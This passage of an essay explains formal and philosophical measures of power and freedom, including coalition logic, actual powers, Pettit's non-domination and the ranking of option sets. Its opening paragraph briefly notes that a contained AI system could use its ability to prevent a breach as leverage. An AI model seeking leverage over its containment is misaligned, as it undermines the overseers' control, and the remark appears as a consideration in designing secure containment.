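Full control is what Garrabrant calls control. Full inability is the new category, since earlier logics of inability counted anyone who cannot ensure S as unable. Wang's example is a vote on a bill. Neither a member with a veto nor an ordinary member can pass the bill alone, but only the member with a veto can stop it. Wang also applies the distinction to containing an AI system. A system that cannot force a breach may still be able to guarantee that none occurs, and it could use this ability as leverage, so a strict design would require full inability.

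The person who wins if she draws a club is "fully unable" with respect to winning, because she can guarantee neither a win nor a loss. This term names the gap that Mandelkern found between "can" and "can't", but it does not distinguish her from someone with a much better or worse chance of winning.

If one side has full control over S, the other side is fully unable with respect to S. Otherwise one side could guarantee S while the other guaranteed that S would not happen. The converse, that one side has full control whenever the other is fully unable, fails in matching pennies. Neither player alone can ensure or prevent a match, although the two together have full control over it. The converse holds if alpha-power and beta-power are the same for both sides. Wang associates this condition with two-player zero-sum games that are determined, meaning that one side can always force the result.

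Wang also proves that each category is *convex*. Suppose R ⊆ S ⊆ T and an agent is fully unable with respect to both R and T. If she could ensure S, she could ensure the larger set T, and if she could prevent S, she could prevent the smaller set R. She can neither ensure T nor prevent R, so she is fully unable with respect to S. The same kind of argument works for the other three categories. So checking R and T is enough to show that an agent is fully unable with respect to every set between them.

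The classification adds no new information about the game. Wang defines all four categories in terms of what a group can ensure, and proves that a logic with a symbol for full inability cannot express anything the older logic couldn't.

### The laws of guaranteed power

The older logic is *coalition logic*, which Marc Pauly developed in the early 2000s. Its central formula, [C]φ, means that the group C can force φ to be true. To find out which principles hold for such formulas, Pauly looked for the conditions that every effectivity function from a game must satisfy. He called a function *playable* if it meets five of them. Here W is the set of outcomes and N is the group of all players.

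- *Liveness.* No group can force the empty set, because something has to happen.
- *Safety.* Every group can force W.
- *Outcome monotonicity.* A group that can force X can force any set that contains X.
- *N-maximality.* If the empty group does not force the complement of X, then N can force X. In other words, all the players together can bring about anything that is not ruled out from the start.
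- *Superadditivity.* If C and D have no members in common, C can force X and D can force Y, then C and D together can force X ∩ Y.

Beta-power violates superadditivity in matching pennies, because the two players would together have to force an outcome that is both a match and a mismatch. For alpha-power, superadditivity holds but sets only a minimum on what a group can force. Each of the two concertgoers can force {b, p} by choosing Bach, so superadditivity implies only that the pair can force the overlap of these two sets, which is still {b, p}. If both choose Bach, however, they are certain to hear it together, so the pair can force {b}.

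Every game gives a playable function, which is easy to check. Pauly's representation theorem adds the converse, that every playable function describes what the players of some game can force. If this is right, the five conditions are a complete list of the laws of guaranteed power.

Goranko and colleagues found that the converse fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. In their counterexample, the outcomes are the natural numbers and there is only one player. She can force exactly the infinite sets, and the empty group can force exactly the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers. All five conditions hold. Superadditivity, for instance, holds because an infinite set is still infinite after losing finitely many members. But no game gives this function. In a one-player game, each option leads to one particular number, so she could force a finite set, the one containing only that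 number.

The error in Pauly's proof concerns the empty group. To show that a group can force X, he has its members choose strategies that steer the outcome into X, but the empty group has no members. Goranko and colleagues repair the theorem by adding the condition that whenever all the players together can force X, they can force some single outcome in X. They call functions that meet this condition *truly playable* and prove that these are exactly the functions that come from games. With finitely many outcomes, every playable function is truly playable, so Pauly's theorem holds for all finite tables. The principles of coalition logic also stay the same.

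Adding a player can replace the extra condition. Goranko and colleagues show that, for any playable function, one can add a "decider" who settles whatever the other players leave open, and the resulting game gives every non-empty group of the original players the same power as before. In *Game Forms for Coalition Effectivity Functions*, Baston and Capretta (2019) planned to formalise Pauly's result in Coq and Agda, two programs that check proofs, and to simplify the construction of the game.

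These theorems guarantee that there is a game behind the function, but they don't identify a unique one. Economists had proved related theorems before Pauly, and *On effectivity functions of game forms* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2010) compares the games that the proofs construct. In the constructions by Moulin in 1983 and Peleg in 1998, the number of strategies can be doubly exponential in the size of the effectivity function, while in the construction by Boros and colleagues it grows only in proportion to that size. So two games can give everyone the same guarantees even though players have vastly more strategies in one than in the other.

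### What a list of guarantees leaves out

The main objection to measuring power by guarantees is that a list of what an agent can guarantee doesn't show which options she has. By outcome monotonicity, if she can guarantee that the outcome will be in a set X, then every larger set containing X also goes on the list, whether or not she has a single option that could lead to every outcome in it.

This view doesn't distinguish the agent in the handshake table from the agent in the single cell. If W = {x, y}, each can ensure {x} and {x, y}. In the handshake table, reaching out can lead to either outcome, but in the single cell, {x, y} counts only because it contains {x}. Beta-power also treats the two agents alike, since the agent in the handshake table can't get a handshake when the other party holds back. Wang's categories don't distinguish them either. Both agents have adverse determination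 over y, although the agent in the single cell "prevents" a handshake only in the sense that none is possible.

The full effectivity function does separate the two tables, because the two parties to the handshake can together force y. A defender of guaranteed power could say that the difference should appear here, since nobody can shake hands alone. On this view, the handshake is part of the pair's power and should not count towards either party's own power.

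This defence does not cover every case. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers*, give an example with two versions, and even the groups have the same guarantees in both. Two robots, a and b, send commands to a warehouse gate at the same time, and a has the higher authority. Robot a can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to b. In one version delegation works. In the other it is broken, and the gate closes whenever a delegates.

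| Robot a's option | Delegation works: b opens | Delegation works: b closes | Delegation is broken: b opens | Delegation is broken: b closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | open | open |
| close | closed | closed | closed | closed |
| delegate | open | closed | closed | closed |

In both versions, a can force either state of the gate, b alone can force neither, and the pair can force whatever a can, so the effectivity functions are identical. Yet a can hand the decision over to b in only one version.

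Kenny had already objected to monotonicity in 1975. He granted that the President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but denied that the President has the power to bring it about that Moscow either is or is not destroyed. He noted that philosophers other than Descartes have denied that power even to God. Mandelkern thinks the argument works for "can bring it about that" but is less sure that it applies to "can".

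Removing the larger sets again doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes sets that match options the agent has. The *nonmonotonic core* of an effectivity function, which Pauly used as a shorter description of the same powers, keeps only the minimal sets, those that contain no other set on the list. The handshake agent has an option with exactly the outcomes x and y, but the core drops {x, y} because it contains {x}. Her core is therefore just {x}, the same as for the single cell.

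### One set of outcomes per option

The solution that Chen and colleagues study is to list the exact set of outcomes that each option leaves possible. For a table C = (A, E, ·), the agent's *actual powers* are

Actual(C) = { {a·e : e ∈ E} : a ∈ A }.

A set of outcomes is one of an agent's actual powers if it contains exactly the outcomes that could result from one of the agent's options. Johan van Benthem, Nick Bezhanishvili and Sebastian Enqvist had earlier studied the same idea under the name "basic power". Adding to the actual powers every set that contains one of them gives the alpha-powers, but the actual powers cannot be recovered from the alpha-powers.

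| Agent | Minimal guarantees | Actual powers |
|---|---|---|
| handshake table | {x} | {x}, {x, y} |
| single cell | {x} | {x} |
| robot a, delegation works | {open}, {closed} | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} |
| robot a, delegation is broken | {open}, {closed} | {open}, {closed} |

Actual powers can describe what an agent leaves open for others. Chen and colleagues connect them to *socially friendly coalition logic*, in which the formula [C](φ; ψ₁, …, ψₖ) means that C has a joint action that guarantees φ and still allows the other players to bring about each of ψ₁ to ψₖ. The handshake agent has an option that guarantees "x or y" and lets the other party bring about y. The agent of the single cell has no such option, and alpha-power cannot express this difference.

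Actual powers satisfy their own laws. Suppose there are two players and finitely many outcomes, and let F be the family of row sets and G the family of column sets. Every row crosses every column, so each set in F shares at least one outcome with each set in G. The rows and columns cover the same cells, so the sets in F together contain the same outcomes as the sets in G.

For two non-empty families, these conditions are also sufficient. Let n be the number of outcomes. Each set X in F gets n rows and each set Y in G gets n columns, with each group of copies numbered from 0 to n − 1. For each pair X and Y, we list the outcomes they share, repeating some if necessary to reach n entries. The cell where copy i of X crosses copy j of Y gets the entry in position i + j, going back to the start of the list when the sum reaches n. Each row for X therefore contains every outcome that X shares with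 each Y. Since the sets in G together contain all of X, the row contains exactly the outcomes in X. The same reasoning applies to the columns.

Chen and colleagues prove representation theorems for two players in a more general setting, which drops three assumptions built into an ordinary table. The first is that players always have an action available, which fails once a game has ended. The second is that their actions are independent, which fails when either of two people can sit on a chair but both can't at once. The third is that a complete set of actions determines the outcome, which fails when tilting a table may or may not break the vase on it. Keeping or dropping each assumption gives eight classes of games. For each class, the paper gives conditions that characterise the actual powers and others that characterise the alpha-powers.

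The two-player conditions for actual power are not sufficient for three players. Player b belongs both to the group of a and b and to the group of b and c, so whatever b does must be part of both groups' actions. The two groups' powers therefore have to fit together in a way that the two-player conditions cannot capture. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, extend the results to any finite number of players. They state the conditions for actual power in terms of the powers themselves for the four classes that do not assume independence, but their conditions for the four that do have to refer to abstract stand-ins for the players' combined actions.

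Actual power avoids the objection about the handshake, but it does not measure how many options an agent has. In matching pennies, both rows contain a match and a mismatch, so the agent has two distinct options but only one actual power, {match, mismatch}. An agent with a single option, whose outcome depends on a coin toss between the same two results, has the same list of actual powers. The list also leaves out which of the environment's moves leads to which outcome, information the player of matching pennies would use if she could see the other coin.

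A defender of alpha-power can also question whether the extra entry in the handshake agent's list, {x, y}, is a power of hers. She has it because the other party can reach out. If the other party could only hold back, both of her options would lead to x, and {x, y} would disappear from her list without any change in what she herself can do. Robot a's ability to delegate likewise depends on b having a real choice. For an agent who cannot rely on anyone else, {x, y} is no better than {x} as a guarantee, and it is worse if she wants to be sure of x.

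## The view that power is independence from another's will

A traveller may depend on a neighbour with a key or on a hillside that may give way, and a list of guarantees doesn't show which. A long tradition in political philosophy separates these cases, holding that a person is free to the extent that other people don't stand in her way and that natural obstacles are a different kind of misfortune. Philosophers in the tradition disagree about whether freedom requires only that nobody interferes with her or also that she is safe from those who could.

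### Open doors

Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguishes two questions about freedom. *Negative liberty* concerns the area within which other people leave a person to do what she is able to do. *Positive liberty* concerns who or what controls her choices.

Only other people can reduce negative liberty. Berlin thinks it would be odd to call a man unfree because he can't jump ten feet high, or because he is blind and can't read. Poverty is a harder case because a man who can't afford bread can't eat it, just as if the law forbade it. Berlin says he will think of himself as unfree only if he believes other people's arrangements keep him poor. So whether an obstacle counts as interference can depend on a theory about its causes.

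Later philosophers made the definition stricter. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, uses a "pure" version, in which a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible for her, whether or not they meant to. If a neighbour builds a three-metre wall that she cannot climb, she is unfree to enter his garden. If the wall is two metres high and she could climb it with huge effort, she is still free to enter. She is free to enter even if he opens a door in the wall and threatens to kill her for using it.

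Carter has a reason for accepting the last case, even though it sounds wrong. Threats and offers both work by making one choice less attractive than another. Offering a driver $10,000 not to park somewhere will usually affect her more than threatening her with a $10 fine. If the fine took away her freedom to park there, the offer would too, and few people think generous offers make anyone less free.

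Berlin compared negative liberty to open doors, and held that a person's liberty depends on how many doors are open to her, whether or not she wants to go through them. He had at first described this liberty as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires, but he corrected himself when he reprinted the lecture in 1969. The earlier description implied, absurdly in Berlin's view, that a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave his cell, and that a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want only what he allowed.

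### The slave of a kindly master

Berlin noticed that, under his definition, a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of negative liberty, perhaps more than a democracy would. Many people would dislike this consequence, but Berlin accepted it because he thought "How far does government interfere with me?" and "Who governs me?" were separate questions.

The philosopher Philip Pettit rejects the separation. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends an idea he traces to the Roman republic, that to be free is to have no master. His central example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. If the master's mood changed, or if somebody less kind inherited the slave, nothing would protect him. Pettit concludes that a person can be unfree without being interfered with. He defines freedom as *non-domination*,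 or not being exposed to another's uncontrolled capacity to interfere.

The word "uncontrolled" matters because interference that a person controls doesn't dominate her. Suppose a woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cabinet and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If he refuses to return it sooner, he interferes with her, but he does so on her instructions, so he doesn't dominate her. Pettit similarly argues that although laws interfere with everyone, they don't dominate citizens who share equally in controlling the government.

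In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit starts from Berlin's reasoning about the prisoner. He argues that if people cannot become free by changing their desires, they cannot become free by ingratiating themselves with the powerful either.

| | Berlin's argument from adaptation | Pettit's argument from ingratiation |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose freedom requires only that | nobody blocks the option she wants | nobody blocks any of her options |
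| Then she could free herself by | ceasing to want a blocked option | flattering a powerful person until he blocks nothing |
| But | changing her desires doesn't free her | flattery doesn't free her |
| So freedom also requires that | the options she doesn't want are open | no one has the power to close them at will |

The two arguments have the same form, but a defender of Berlin can reply that the prisoner who charms the warder into unlocking his cell seems to have gained some freedom, since his door is now open, while the prisoner who learns to love his cell is still locked in. Pettit can answer that the door stays open only while the warder remains charmed. Anyone who already thinks that freedom requires protection against a change of mind will find this answer decisive, but it may not persuade someone who doubts that requirement.

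### One cell, one column, every column

None of these philosophers uses tables of options and moves, so what follows translates their views into those terms. Suppose the traveller has two roads, each with a gate her neighbour can lock.

| | locks neither gate | locks the hill gate | locks the valley gate | locks both gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the hill road | arrives by the hill | stuck | arrives by the hill | stuck |
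| take the valley road | arrives by the valley | arrives by the valley | stuck | stuck |

Suppose the neighbour has locked the hill gate. If the traveller gives up wanting the hill road and takes the valley road, she arrives, so nothing frustrates her. Berlin would look at the whole column and find the hill road closed. If she then charms her neighbour into unlocking the gate, the first column becomes the actual one, and both roads are open. Pettit would look at all four columns, since the neighbour could still choose any of them, and find neither road secure.

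Let S(a) be the set of outcomes in which option a succeeds, a* the option she takes, and e* the column actually played.

- Non-frustration: a*·e* ∈ S(a*).
- Non-interference: a·e* ∈ S(a) for every option a.
- Non-domination: a·e ∈ S(a) for every option a and every column e that the other party could choose.

Each condition implies the one before it. Adaptation changes a*, and ingratiation changes e*, but neither changes the table, so neither can affect whether she meets the non-domination condition.

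The condition also requires more than alpha-power over a single result, which is the power to guarantee that result whatever others do. The traveller has alpha-power over arriving if at least one road is safe from her neighbour. But her choice between the two roads is undominated only if both are safe. She then controls which road she arrives by, in Garrabrant's sense that she can both ensure and prevent her arrival by a given road.

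The translation loses some of Pettit's theory. It would have to leave out columns for landslides and columns in which the neighbour locks the gate on the traveller's own instructions, but nothing in the table marks them. For Pettit, it is also enough that nobody could interfere with impunity, even if interference is physically possible.

### Counting what she can do together

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the pure negative definition, reply that Pettit has underestimated it. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, explains that they were disputing the meaning of freedom, not the policies that republicans recommend. Their reply has two parts, and a column can show how the first works if the column represents a neighbour's whole policy.

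| | kind neighbour | vain neighbour | hostile neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| flatter him, then travel | travels | travels | stuck |
| travel without flattering him | travels | stuck | stuck |

If the traveller flatters the vain neighbour, he never locks a gate, and an observer would see no interference. But his column still contains "stuck", because he would lock the gate if she didn't flatter him. Carter holds that a person is already unfree to do something if somebody would stop her if she tried. The definition of non-interference covers every option in the actual column, so it reflects what she loses by having to flatter him. The philosopher Jonah Goldwater similarly argues that the supposed examples of unfreedom without interference do involve interference.

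What she loses is a combination of actions. Carter observes that he is probably free to shoot a policeman on any one of three days, but not on all three, since he would be in prison after the first. He therefore measures freedom by sets of actions that a person can perform together. If P can do only one of x, y and z, while Q can do any combination of them, P has three sets available and Q has seven:

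P: {x}, {y}, {z}

Q: {x}, {y}, {z}, {x, y}, {x, z}, {y, z}, {x, y, z}.

This also explains how threats reduce freedom without making any single action impossible. A bandit who says "Your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep her money or to walk away, but not to do both.

The other part of the reply is to weight each set by the probability that somebody would prevent it if the person tried. Let p₁, …, pₙ be these probabilities for the n sets that she could otherwise perform. Carter calls their total her *expected preclusion*:

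p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The higher the total, the less free she is. Suppose the traveller can refuse to flatter her neighbour on Monday (x) and travel on Tuesday (y), so that the sets are {x}, {y} and {x, y}. If her neighbour is certain to lock the gate when she refuses, he prevents only {x, y}, and the total is 1. If there is a one in ten chance that he would, the total is 0.1. If he will lock the gate on Tuesday whatever she does, he prevents both {y} and {x, y}, and the total is 2. Carter likewise concludes that, in general, carrying out a threat of violence reduces freedom more than making it, because actual violence removes every set that contains the blocked action, while a threat removes only some of them.

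On this measure, a slave with a kindly master is freer than a slave with a cruel one, and usually much less free than someone who isn't a slave. In *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) accept that a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else. But the master would have to be extremely unlikely ever to interfere, whatever the slave did, and extremely unlikely to sell the slave, give him away, or die without having arranged for his release. They regard this case as wildly unrealistic.

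The reply accounts for nearly everything that makes the slave's position frightening in practice. But it doesn't refute Pettit, who can illustrate his definition with the unrealistic case of a slave who is certain to get his master's permission but still needs it. Carter's measure is of how much the slave can expect to do, whereas non-domination concerns whose decision that depends on. The slave could reasonably want to know both, and he can't learn the second from a single total.

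### Independence without a test of fairness

Pettit's definition differs from Berlin's in two ways. It requires the absence of interference to be *robust*, meaning that it must hold in a range of possible situations as well as the actual one. It also counts only *arbitrary* interference, which people can carry out at will without having to respect the interests of those affected. List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, keep the first change and reject the second, so that a person is free to do something only if constraints on it, arbitrary or not, are robustly absent.

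List and Valentini reject the test of arbitrariness because it makes judgments about freedom depend on judgments about what is fair. If a fair law under proper public control puts a thief in prison, Pettit's definition implies that the law does not dominate him. It seems more natural to say that the prison takes away his freedom and then ask whether this is justified. List and Valentini can say this because they count an obstacle as a source of unfreedom exactly when it is appropriate to ask for a justification, even if a good one exists.

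Carter and Shnayderman object that nobody could ever be free in this sense. A passer-by could stab a pedestrian, and a waiter could poison a diner. Almost everyone is always within reach of somebody who could kill them, and death would prevent all their later actions. They rewrite List and Valentini's passage about the slave, replacing him with Mark, whose wife owns a kitchen knife and could stab him while he naps. If the slave is unfree to nap because he could do so only with his master's consent, then Mark seems equally unfree. It also wouldn't matter to Mark's freedom whether his wife was about to stab him, since he would have none left to lose.

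Looking only at nearby possibilities doesn't solve this problem. It excludes murder by a loving wife, because she would have to act out of character, but it also excludes cruelty by a kindly master for the same reason, so, as Carter and Shnayderman argue, his slave would count as free. Both possibilities depend only on somebody's decision, so a test that excludes the murder and includes the cruelty has to refer to something else.

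An obvious difference is that the law allows the master to interfere but forbids Mark's wife to stab him. Carter and Shnayderman give two reasons why List and Valentini can't use this difference. First, one can ask for a justification of physical dangers as well as legal permissions, so both should count as sources of unfreedom on List and Valentini's own test. Second, the law permits much everyday obstruction, such as Mark's wife getting to the bathroom before him or his neighbour mowing the lawn while he is trying to nap. These permissions are trivial compared with a master's permission to confine a slave, which suggests that the extent of a permission should matter. But a theory that weighed permissions by their extent would no longer say that the mere possibility of interference makes someone unfree.

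Laws that treat everyone alike raise a further problem. List and Valentini discuss the Patriot Act, which gave the United States government wide powers of surveillance and detention. Carter and Shnayderman compare its effects on Joe, a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. The government acquires the same powers over both, so on the independence view they lose the same amount of freedom. If freedom depends on the probability of interference, Musa loses far more. This comparison favours the probability measure, although Joe might still object to the government having such powers over him.

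Moen's *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2023) gives a more general reason to think that freedom as independence is impossible. Freedom has scope (how much a person can do) and robustness (how well protected she is when she does it), and increasing one tends to reduce the other. Making Mark perfectly safe from kitchen knives, for instance, would mean taking them away from everybody, including people who only want to cook. In terms of the table, deleting a column to protect one person removes a row from somebody else's table. Berlin made the same point about law by quoting the saying "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". Moen thinks that pure negative freedom escapes the objection and that republican freedom may do so too, but finds Pettit's requirement of protection too vague for a definite answer.

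### Everyone else as a single opponent

Pettit's answer to the case of the kitchen knife is that in a well-run state, Mark's wife couldn't stab him with impunity, so her ability to stab him doesn't amount to domination. But a group large enough to take over the state wouldn't have to fear punishment.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit's theory requires a group that could dominate any individual citizen. To avoid being dominated by their government, citizens must together have the power to resist it, but then they must also have the power to dominate any one of themselves. With three citizens, for example, any two might be able to overpower the third. Each citizen is therefore at the mercy of either a government the people can't resist or a people strong enough to resist it. Moen lists several earlier versions of the charge that nobody can have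 republican freedom, starting with one by Gerald Gaus in 2003.

In the table, the difficulty comes from the phrase "every column". If one citizen's options are the rows and the joint actions of everyone else are the columns, there is a column in which they all act against her. The table is the same whether they have a leader and a plan or have never met, and so is alpha-power.

Pettit answers that only actual coalitions dominate people. A gang with a leader can already act as a group, but strangers who might form a gang are not yet an agent with power over anybody. In the table, this means deleting the columns that no existing person or organised group could choose.

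Critics reply that this answer threatens the other half of the theory. Citizens who could rise against a bad government are often unorganised too. If the mere possibility that they would coordinate gives them power over the government, the possibility that they would coordinate against an individual should give them power over her. A republican can say that the cases differ, because elections, courts and a habit of public protest prepare people to resist a government, and nothing comparable prepares them to attack a random neighbour. This seems true of many societies, but it is a claim about people's expectations of each other and their dispositions to act, and both come in degrees.

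Kramer argued, as Carter and Shnayderman report, that nobody can rule out some group acquiring the means to dominate others, and that institutions can only make this less likely. Some republicans accept that distant threats never disappear, and take this to show how fragile freedom is and how much it depends on social and economic conditions. This answer keeps non-domination as an ideal that societies can approach, and it explains why they should prevent dangerous concentrations of power before anyone uses them. But if republicans rank societies by how remote the threats are, it becomes harder to say how their ranking differs from one based on probability.

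### A handshake needs permission

In the handshake table, the agent can always prevent outcome y, but she can't get it without the other party's agreement. If freedom requires that every outcome she might want be available no matter what others choose, then the other party dominates her with respect to y, and anyone else whose company or help she might want dominates her in the same way.

Removing this dependence would be worse, because the agent could ensure a handshake only if the other party lost the power to refuse one.

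A better solution is to describe what she is free to do as offering her hand. In the original table, an offer that the other party ignores gives the same outcome x as no offer at all. With a finer set of outcomes, the two are different:

| | other holds back | other reaches out |
|---|---|---|
| hold back | nobody offers | only the other offers |
| reach out | only she offers | they shake hands |

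She now controls whether she offers her hand, because each row settles this whatever he does. He has the same control over his own offer. If he refuses, he takes away nothing she could have done alone, which also fits Berlin's description of interference as preventing someone from doing what they could otherwise do. On this reading, neither dominates the other, and y is something they can do together by using their separate freedoms.

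If the other party promises never to reach out, only the single cell remains of the original table. His will no longer affects the outcome, so the agent meets the condition for non-domination perfectly, but she does so because x is the only result she can secure and she has no choice to make. Before the promise, she could have shaken hands if he agreed. Now she is independent of him but can't shake hands at all. Berlin would not have called this an ideal of freedom. He thought it wrong to leave a person only one open door, however good the view through it and however kind the motives for closing the others.

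## The view that power is the number and variety of options

Berlin's comparison of liberty to open doors raises the practical problem of how to compare two people who have different doors open to them. Welfare economists took up this problem because their usual methods did not address it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Economists using the usual methods consider only the career she ends up with, so they rate her situation the same whether civil engineering is the only career open to her or one of many good ones.

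In this literature, Jill's situation is a *menu*, a non-empty set of alternatives from which she picks one and gets it. The aim is to rank menus by how much freedom they give. A ≽ B means menu A gives at least as much freedom as menu B, A ≻ B means it gives more, and A ~ B means the two give the same amount.

### Three axioms and a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking.

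- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* For any alternatives x and y, {x} ~ {y}. Someone with a single alternative has no choice, whatever that alternative is.
- *Strict monotonicity.* If x and y are different, {x, y} ≻ {x}. Having two alternatives gives more freedom than having only one of them.
- *Independence.* If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new alternative to both menus, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they compare.

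They also assumed that the ranking is transitive and that every menu ties with itself. They proved that, with finitely many alternatives, only one ranking satisfies all this:

A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many alternatives as B.

An example with four careers shows why. Indifference gives {acting} ~ {carpentry}, and adding baking to both gives {acting, baking} ~ {baking, carpentry}. Indifference also gives {baking} ~ {dentistry}, and adding carpentry to both gives {baking, carpentry} ~ {carpentry, dentistry}. By transitivity, {acting, baking} ~ {carpentry, dentistry}, although the two menus share no careers. Exchanging one career at a time in the same way shows that any two menus of the same size tie.

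Comparing menus of different sizes requires strict monotonicity, which gives {acting, baking} ≻ {acting}. Adding carpentry to both menus gives {acting, baking, carpentry} ≻ {acting, carpentry}. Since {acting, carpentry} ranks equally with every other pair, a menu of three options ranks above any menu of two, and the same argument works for larger menus.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they saw the theorem as a kind of impossibility result and thought counting so crude that at least one of the axioms must be rejected.

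Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one makes rankings depend only on the number of alternatives. If adding a second alternative only has to avoid reducing freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If independence applies only to adding alternatives, not removing them, one can also count alternatives up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of three, for example, a menu of four ties with a menu of forty. Every remaining ranking still depends only on the number of alternatives, so Foster concludes that the indifference axiom is mainly responsible.

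Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, dropped indifference and kept the other two axioms. Any ranking that gives each alternative a positive weight and orders menus by total weight satisfies both. The two axioms therefore settle a comparison only when one menu contains the other, because otherwise the weights can be chosen to favour either menu.

### Red cars and dismal alternatives

Pattanaik and Xu illustrated the problem with counting by means of transport. The menus {train} and {blue car} tie because each has one alternative. Adding a red car to both gives

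{train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}.

But someone who can choose between a train and a car seems obviously freer than someone who can choose only the colour of her car. Merging duplicates, as Garrabrant does with the rows of a table, doesn't capture this difference, because two cars of different colours aren't duplicates. The black and red umbrellas likewise counted as two options, even though they differed only if somebody played a prank. Weighting the options doesn't capture the difference either, because the red car would have the same weight whether the alternative was a train or another car.

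Amartya Sen, an economist who argued for judging people's lives by what they are able to do and be, instead blamed Pattanaik and Xu's result on the neglect of preferences. He made this objection in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, his 1990 reply to a collection of essays that included theirs. Foster uses an example of Sen's with two menus, one containing a great, a terrific and a wonderful alternative, and the other a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting the alternatives ranks the menus equally, and it implies that adding another dismal alternative increases a person's freedom as much as adding another wonderful one.

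The simplest way to bring in preferences is to rank menus by their best alternative. If u(x) is how much Jill likes x, the value of menu A is

U(A) = the maximum of u(x) over all x in A.

Economists call the value of a menu's best option its *indirect utility*, U. On this measure, dismal alternatives add nothing to a menu that includes a wonderful one, and a second car adds nothing unless Jill prefers its colour. But U gives a menu containing only civil engineering the same value as a menu of every career, because Jill will choose civil engineering from either. U therefore measures only Jill's welfare, whereas the economists wanted a measure of freedom that was distinct from welfare.

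Foster identifies a property that this ranking has and counting lacks. If menu A gives at least as much freedom as menu B, and at least as much as menu D, then A gives at least as much as B and D together. Civil engineering alone is at least as good for Jill as teaching alone, banking alone and so on, so the property implies that it gives her at least as much freedom as all of them together. That is reasonable if the only purpose of a menu is to supply the best result, but it gives no weight to choice itself.

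Van Hees replies to Sen that preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is, but not how much of it she has. This is in the spirit of Berlin's correction that a prisoner doesn't become free by ceasing to want to leave his cell. Sen suggested a compromise in 1991, under which set A gives at least as much freedom as set B if each alternative in B can be matched with its own alternative in A that is at least as good. If Jill likes engineering best, then teaching, then banking, {engineering, banking} ranks above {teaching}. But {engineering} and {teaching, banking} are unranked, because the first has the best alternative and the second has more of them. Foster reports that with five alternatives, no two of them equally good, this method leaves only about 15% of comparisons undecided.

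The compromise still doesn't explain why Jill should care about alternatives she is certain to reject. Foster considers such mixtures of quality and quantity ad hoc until someone explains why she should.

### Tastes one might come to have

One answer is that Jill may not be certain what she will want. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner. She will eat only one, but she has a reason to keep both available.

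Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who rank menus in this way. For them, a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu inside it, and two menus together may be better than either alone. Kreps also required that if adding some alternatives to a menu is worth nothing, adding them is still worth nothing once the menu has grown in other ways. He proved that anyone whose complete and transitive ranking meets these conditions ranks menus as if she were unsure of her future tastes. In Sadowski's notation, the value of a menu is

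V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) · max over x in A of uₛ(x),

where s runs over the tastes she might turn out to have, μ(s) is the weight of taste s, and uₛ(x) is how much she would like x if she had that taste. The formula values a menu by the best alternative for each taste and then adds up the results.

Foster's example is Kamala, who likes Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dance scenes and no fights, and on other nights she wants fights and no dancing. Film w has five more dance scenes than fight scenes, film y has equal numbers, and film z has three more fight scenes than dance scenes. So w is worth 5 on a dance night and −5 on a fight night, y is worth 0 on either, and z is worth −3 and 3. If both moods are equally likely, the menus have these values:

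| Menu | Best film on a dance night | Best film on a fight night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {w} | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| {y} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {z} | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| {y, z} | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| {w, y} | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| {w, z} | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| {w, y, z} | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The three films are equally valuable on their own, but the pairs are not, so independence fails. The best pair has a good film for each mood. Adding y to that pair would add no value, because Kamala would never watch it. A second film just like w would also add no value. The formula accounts for both worthless alternatives and near-duplicates, and it explains why a film that Kamala doesn't watch tonight may still have been worth having.

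How well this works depends on the list of possible tastes. If there is only one, V is the indirect utility U again. At the other extreme, every strict order of preference is equally likely. If an alternative's value is then the number of alternatives ranked below it, plus one, and there are three alternatives, menus of one, two and three are worth 2, 8/3 and 3 on average. Foster points out that this ranks menus by size, so somebody who knew nothing about Kamala's tastes would use Pattanaik and Xu's count. This makes counting look less arbitrary, though people usually know something about each other's tastes.

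The formula also depends on when Kamala learns her mood. The table assumes that she learns it before picking a film, much as the agent with the umbrella looked out of the window before going out. If she had to book a ticket in advance, she might choose y because its value is never below 0, and removing it from the menu would then matter to her. Foster credits Sen with drawing attention to this order of events.

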